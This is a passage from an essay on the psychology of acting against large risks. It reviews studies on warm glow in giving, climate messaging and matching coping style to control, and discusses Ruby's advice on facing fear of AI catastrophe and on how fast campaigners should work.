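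Perhaps the second group disliked not knowing which child they would help. Later experiments therefore named the child and measured "warm glow", the good feeling people expect from giving. In one of them, 543 Americans rated it from 0 to 100. In the first scenario they saw, the average was 54.9 when the child they could help appeared alone, 50.8 when there was also one child they couldn't help, and 47.1 when there were six they couldn't help. However, people who could help two of three children gave slightly higher ratings than those who saw only the two they could help, though the difference could have been chance.

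The last two experiments suggest a reason for the effect. Showing neutral shapes instead of the six children didn't lower the ratings, so the extra pictures weren't just distracting. Unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark, lowered the ratings about as much as the children had, even though a picture of a shark is no evidence that feeding a child is useless. People seem to have mixed the bad feeling from one picture with the good feeling from another, so "inefficacy" may be a misleading name for the effect.

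Västfjäll and colleagues measured donations only in the first experiment, and they admit that the link between warm glow and giving isn't entirely clear. They also never showed participants more than six children they couldn't help. Still, it's easy to imagine the same effect in a catastrophe. Suppose a man with a boat can rescue four people from a flood that has trapped 2,000. Knowing about the other 1,996 will probably make the rescue feel worse, but it is just as valuable to the four. The researchers compare this effect to an optical illusion, which can persist even when you know it is false. If so, the man can't wait for the rescue to feel worthwhile before he acts.

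### Gloomy messages about the climate

The largest experiment on this subject, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of warming. Others included writing a letter for a child to read in the future and an appeal to work together. A control group read a literary passage.

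Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about the climate on social media. They could then do a dull task, searching a page of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

The gloomy message increased sharing the most, by 12.1%, but people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also seemed to lower support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change.

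Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest learned helplessness as one possible reason, since the message may have made the problem look so big that planting a tree seemed futile. However, the methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people who have set aside fifteen minutes for a survey may run out of time. Writing the letter reduced tree planting too, although describing your own efforts to a child seems unlikely to make you feel helpless. When the researchers adjusted for time, some negative effects remained, but five other methods now seemed to increase planting. The experiment gives good evidence that sharing and effort can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that helplessness is the cause.

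### Imagining a disaster that you could prevent

In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) tested a different set of 17 methods on 7,624 American adults. They asked participants how much more or less they intended to drive, eat vegan meals, donate and volunteer, among other actions.

The most effective method was having people imagine themselves in a bad future that climate change could cause but that action could prevent. This raised their fear, anger and intention to act. Imagining a fictional character in the same future worked less well, and imagining a good future didn't measurably raise intentions to act. Writing a letter to a child they knew was the second most effective method, close behind the first. Making a detailed plan for one action also helped, as did listing the personal benefits of acting, such as better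 health.

The two methods that did most to make people think actions had more impact were telling them which actions reduce emissions and having them calculate their carbon footprint, which large environmental organisations promote. Neither made people intend to do more. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people fail to act because they think action is useless, since the researchers asked how much impact an action would have if many people did it. Someone can give a high answer and still think her own contribution is worthless, like the woman in the drought. Also, the two methods that did most to raise people's confidence in their own ability, the letter and the list of benefits, did raise their intentions.

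Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions within minutes of the exercise, and only among people who accepted that humans are changing the climate. These limits matter, since the letter raised Americans' intentions in this study but reduced the number of trees people planted in the 63-country experiment.

Getting people to act is hard but may be possible. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* cites an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people take part in grassroots climate advocacy or activism, and reports an intervention that increased advocacy, activism and civic participation. When so few people take part, even a large proportional increase could add very few people.

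### Coping that fits the amount of control

Psychologists often divide coping into two kinds. Problem-focused coping means trying to change the situation, and emotion-focused coping means trying to change how you feel about it. A tenant with a leaking roof can phone the landlord or try to feel calmer about the leak. A common claim is that the first kind suits situations you can control and the second suits those you can't. *Flexible Emotion Regulation* quotes a similar view, that adapting well depends less on any one method than on being able to switch between methods. In the study it quotes from, people who were better at both showing and hiding emotion on request had less distress later.

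Allison Troy, Amanda Shallcross and Iris Mauss tested the claim in 2013 with 170 people who had been through recent stress. They studied reappraisal, a kind of emotion-focused coping in which you think about a situation more positively. To measure how good each person was at it, they showed sad film clips, asked people to reappraise them, and recorded how sad they felt.

The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health* that people who were better at reappraisal had fewer symptoms of depression when their stress was uncontrollable, as with a spouse's illness, but more symptoms when it was more controllable. Troy suggests that reappraisal may do harm when people could change the situation instead. For example, a tenant who learns not to mind a leaking roof may not ask the landlord to fix it.

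The study can't establish this, because nobody assigned people to be good or bad at reappraisal, or to have one kind of stress or the other. But the explanation is plausible, and Ford and Troy (2019) later described how reappraisal can fail to make you feel better or get in the way of something else you want. (Troy, Shallcross and Mauss also published a *Corrigendum* to their study, which anyone relying on its exact figures should check.)

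### What if you misjudge your control?

People often misjudge how much control they have, so they can easily choose the wrong kind of coping. A tenant who wrongly believes his landlord never answers will try to manage his feelings instead of calling. A tenant who calls every day after his landlord has gone bankrupt and vanished will only make himself miserable.

These mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose trying to fix the roof takes 3 units of effort, and a dry room is worth 20. If q is the chance that trying will work, the expected value of trying is

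20q − 3

So he should phone the landlord if he thinks the chance of getting help is more than 15%. He can be fairly sure that the landlord won't help and still have good reason to phone first and accept the rain afterwards.

A catastrophe complicates the matching rule further, because the rule is about what keeps a person well, which can differ from what does the most good. If the civil servant wanted only to protect her mood, she might do best to treat the pandemic like a spouse's illness and work on her feelings about it. But her small influence over the pandemic was worth more to other people than her year on the buses.

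She can use both kinds of coping, each for a different part of the problem. Robertson's advice to list which parts you control works well here. Problem-focused coping suits the draft on her desk, and emotion-focused coping suits the news from abroad that keeps her awake. But she could become so good at emotion-focused coping that she stops noticing when the draft needs work.

### Accepting the feeling but not the situation

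Ruby tries to avoid this danger in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*. He compares expecting an AI catastrophe to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone else has the illness too. He recommends accepting the resulting grief and fear without accepting the situation that causes them. The essay draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to make room for painful feelings while pursuing what they value.

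Ruby's rule is that you may change a feeling by making your beliefs more accurate or by changing the world, but not by believing something false or by turning your attention away so that you deal with the problem less well. Keeping a gratitude list is fine because it reminds you of good things alongside the bad ones, but playing addictive video games isn't, because they distract you from the bad ones.

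If neither permitted method works, you let the feeling stay. Ruby thinks almost any emotion is tolerable and that fighting one makes it worse. A frightened person might notice her fear, pause, and ask whether what she is about to do would help with the danger or only get rid of the fear. The pause gives her a chance to choose deliberately between these two responses, which are steps 3 and 4 of Witte's model.

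Ruby also notices a temptation to become certain of doom. Uncertainty is hard to bear, and bad news hurts less if you had no hope to lose. This fits Witte's model well. Someone who announces that everyone is definitely going to die may be controlling her fear, since she then has no reason to look for anything to do, even though she may seem to be facing the danger more bravely than anyone else.

None of the experiments above tested this advice. One advantage it has over the reappraisal that Troy studied is that a person who accepts her fear, rather than talking herself out of it, keeps whatever motive the fear gives her. But the shark picture suggests a drawback. Ruby says a good meal is sometimes a bit less enjoyable with doom in mind, and thinks this is bearable. If a bad feeling also makes helping people less rewarding, someone who lets herself feel it fully may have to rely more on habit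 and less on enjoyment to keep helping.

One reader thought Ruby's effort to keep looking at doom sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder. They suggested spending a few minutes privately imagining that the probability of doom is close to zero, since believing that for two minutes harms nobody. Ruby had already recommended exposure and response prevention to readers who can't think about anything else. In this therapy, people face what frightens them without their usual rituals, which may include checking the news about AI forty times a day.

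### Panic and sustained work

Panic can make people less effective, even when it looks like a sign that they take a danger seriously. Some campaigners on AI risk tell themselves that they need to keep going for only three years, after which they will either have succeeded or be dead. They may then neglect anything that takes longer, such as building an organisation whose first protests will be small, and hope instead for a video that might change millions of minds within days. Ruby warns that desperation to escape a feeling can push people to act while making them less effective. An earlier guide by Ruby advised readers to be patient about helping and not to act rashly or unilaterally.

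Calm isn't always better, because some people find that anger at those who impose a risk on everyone else keeps them working. The two most effective exercises in Sinclair's study also made people angrier. The exercises changed other things too, so the anger may not have caused the rise in people's intentions, but the result is still a reason not to treat every strong feeling as an obstacle.

Whether to work at a pace you can keep up depends partly on how long you expect to have. Suppose a campaigner can work 70 hours a week for one year before she burns out and has to stop, or 40 hours a week for as long as there is anything to do. If there is a 20% chance each year that the matter will be settled by the end of that year, for better or worse, she will have five years on average. The slower pace then gives her

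40 × 5 = 200

against 70 for the sprint, measured in weekly hours multiplied by years. The sprint gives more hours only if the yearly chance is above about 57%.

An hour of work may be worth more now than later, for instance if a parliament is about to vote, which would favour working harder at first. Some people also object that if everyone plans for a long campaign, nobody will be ready for a danger that comes early. That is a good reason for some people to work on whatever could help within a year. But they should check that their work really could help that soon, because a person can spend seventy hours a week being frightened and get very little done.
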